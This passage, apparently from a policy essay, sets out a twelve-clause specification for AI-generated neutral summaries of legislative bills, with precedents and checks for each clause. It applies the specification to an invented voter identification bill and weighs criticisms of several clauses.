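|---|---|---|
| 1. Use only the dated text of the bill and the current text of the laws it amends. Ignore the sponsor, the title and any statement of purpose that has no legal effect. List any law that is missing. | The Laken Riley Act changed within weeks, and Australian authors are encouraged to read a bill before its sponsor's memorandum | Software records the version and removes the sponsor's name, and an analyst confirms that the laws are the right ones |
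| 2. List the provisions before drafting. Treat one as important if it creates or ends a right, duty, crime or benefit, changes who qualifies, or raises or spends money. Include every important provision. If they don't fit in 250 words, name the subjects left out. | Oregon's digest of House Bill 2002 omitted the age limit in the disputed parental consent rule | Reviewers from both parties make their own lists before reading the summary |
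| 3. Put an exception, or help with meeting a requirement, in the same sentence as the rule. Otherwise follow the bill's order. | A Missouri judge gave the power to ban late abortions together with its exceptions | An analyst compares each rule with its exceptions |
| 4. For each change, explain what the law is now. | Utah's ballot text presented a weaker protection as a new one | An analyst reads the amended law, and testers check that bills from both sides get the same treatment |
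| 5. Use plain verbs such as "requires", "permits", "directs", "creates" and "repeals". Use an adjective only to narrow a noun. | Oregon's list of verbs, and Utah's misleading "strengthen" and "clarifying" | A program flags other verbs and all adjectives for an analyst |
| 6. Describe disputed things in plain words that cover the same cases as the legal term. If no such words exist, use the legal term and mark it as the law's. | Arizona's "unborn human being", and CRS's "aliens under federal law" | Reviewers substitute the other side's term and see whether the sentence now looks partisan |
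| 7. State legal effects. Leave out motives, predictions, arguments for or against, and figures from outside the bill and the laws it amends. | Oregon's ban on favourable argument, extended to hostile argument, and Ohio's figure about the popularity of existing rules | A checker matches every claim to a passage |
| 8. If a clause seems to have two reasonable readings with different results, report both to the reviewer. | The federal rule on acknowledging uncertainty, and George Gopen's warning that legal texts always have another reading | The office runs the model several times and sends any disagreement to a lawyer, who decides whether to publish both readings |
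| 9. Give the main sums of money and the maximum penalty for any new crime. End with the effective date. | Colorado's practice on amounts and Oregon's on penalties and dates | A program searches for the figures |
| 10. Aim for a Flesch score of 60 by using shorter words and sentences. Never remove a provision to reach it. | Oregon's digests often passed the test by being vague | A program compares the provisions in each draft |
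| 11. Write the same summary whoever asks. If someone wants a persuasive text, write it separately and label it as argument. | Congressional staff use the same chatbots for summaries and talking points | Testers ask for the summary after different conversations |
| 12. Correct any false statement, missing important provision, or wrong date, sum or penalty. Publish the old text, the new text and any change to these instructions. | Oregon's undefined "material error", and the softened CRS tax report of 2012 | Outsiders read a public log |

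Clause 11 relies on the Model Spec's order of authority, under which developers set limits for an application and users direct the model within them. The office would act as the developer, so a staffer could not change the official summary by asking, but could still get talking points.

### The specification applied to the invented bill

Three of the four provisions in the invented voter identification bill are important under clause 2, and clause 9 requires the fourth, the effective date. A summary that follows the specification could read:

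> The bill requires voters to show photo ID to vote in person and directs the state to give a free ID card to anyone without one. It repeals same-day registration, so people would have to register before the day they vote. The bill takes effect 60 days before the next general election.

The summary covers all four provisions, and the bill supports each statement. By a hand count, it scores about 67 on the Flesch test. With "identification" instead of "ID", it would score about 55 and miss the target, so using the shorter word meets the target without removing any content.

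The model should also send the reviewer three notes. First, it doesn't have the text of the current rules on identification at the polls, so it can't meet clause 4's requirement to explain what voters show now. Second, it lacks the ordinary registration deadline, so "an earlier day" could mean the day before or a month before. Third, the bill has no explicit statement that the free card counts as photo identification. That is the natural reading, but a lawyer should check it, because the card would be useless at the polls if that reading were wrong.

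The notes go to the reviewer because publishing a list of what a bill leaves unclear can be a form of criticism, as in Arizona's 2013 tax case.

A matched-pair test would then ask for a summary of the opposite bill. An even-handed model might write:

> The bill repeals the requirement that voters show photo ID to vote in person and the state's duty to give a free ID card to anyone without one. It also lets people register and vote on the same day. Current law requires them to register on an earlier day. The bill takes effect 60 days before the next general election.

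If the model explained current law for only one of the bills, or used "scraps" in one summary and "repeals" in the other, a reviewer would see the difference at once.

### Clauses that a reasonable critic would reject

Clause 7 is the most likely to draw objections. The summary of the invented bill leaves out both lower turnout, a reason someone might oppose the bill, and fraud prevention, a reason someone might support it. Critics could cite the practice of Missouri's courts and Australia's parliamentary library. But a summary of about 60 words has no room for evidence, so an office that adopts the clause should link each summary to a paper that covers the arguments, if one exists.

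The majority on Arizona's Supreme Court, which defended the use of the statute's own words, would have disliked Clause 6. A critic could add that asking for a "plain description" lets the model use one side's vocabulary while appearing to avoid both sides' terms. An approved list of terms would limit the model's choice of words.

The order in clause 3 can favour a sponsor. Putting the free card in the first sentence softens the requirement before readers reach the repeal, and an opponent could fairly ask for the repeal to come first. Ranking by importance, as Colorado does, would allow that, but the model would have to decide what matters most, whereas a reviewer can check that a summary follows the bill's own order without making a political judgement.

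The experiments with ballot wording suggest that Clause 4 may make readers more reluctant to accept a change. Supporters of the invented bill could object that the summary overemphasizes what voters would lose. The clause is defensible only if the office applies it to every bill, including those that create something new.

Sponsors may dislike clause 1 because their statement of purpose is part of the text that legislators vote on. The exception for statements with legal effect would keep the "fundamental right" in Oregon's House Bill 2002 but drop "to restore confidence in government". Lawyers will sometimes disagree about whether a statement has legal effect, since a court may use a purpose clause to interpret the rest of an act.

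The definition of importance in clause 2 can also be criticised. It would count a $500 grant as important but exclude a change to a technical definition that decides whether thousands of firearms are legal, unless the model recognised that the change affects who has committed a crime. An office could add a threshold for money and tell the model to trace each definition to the rules that use it. The office would probably need to revise the clause again after reviewers compared their lists on a few hundred real bills.
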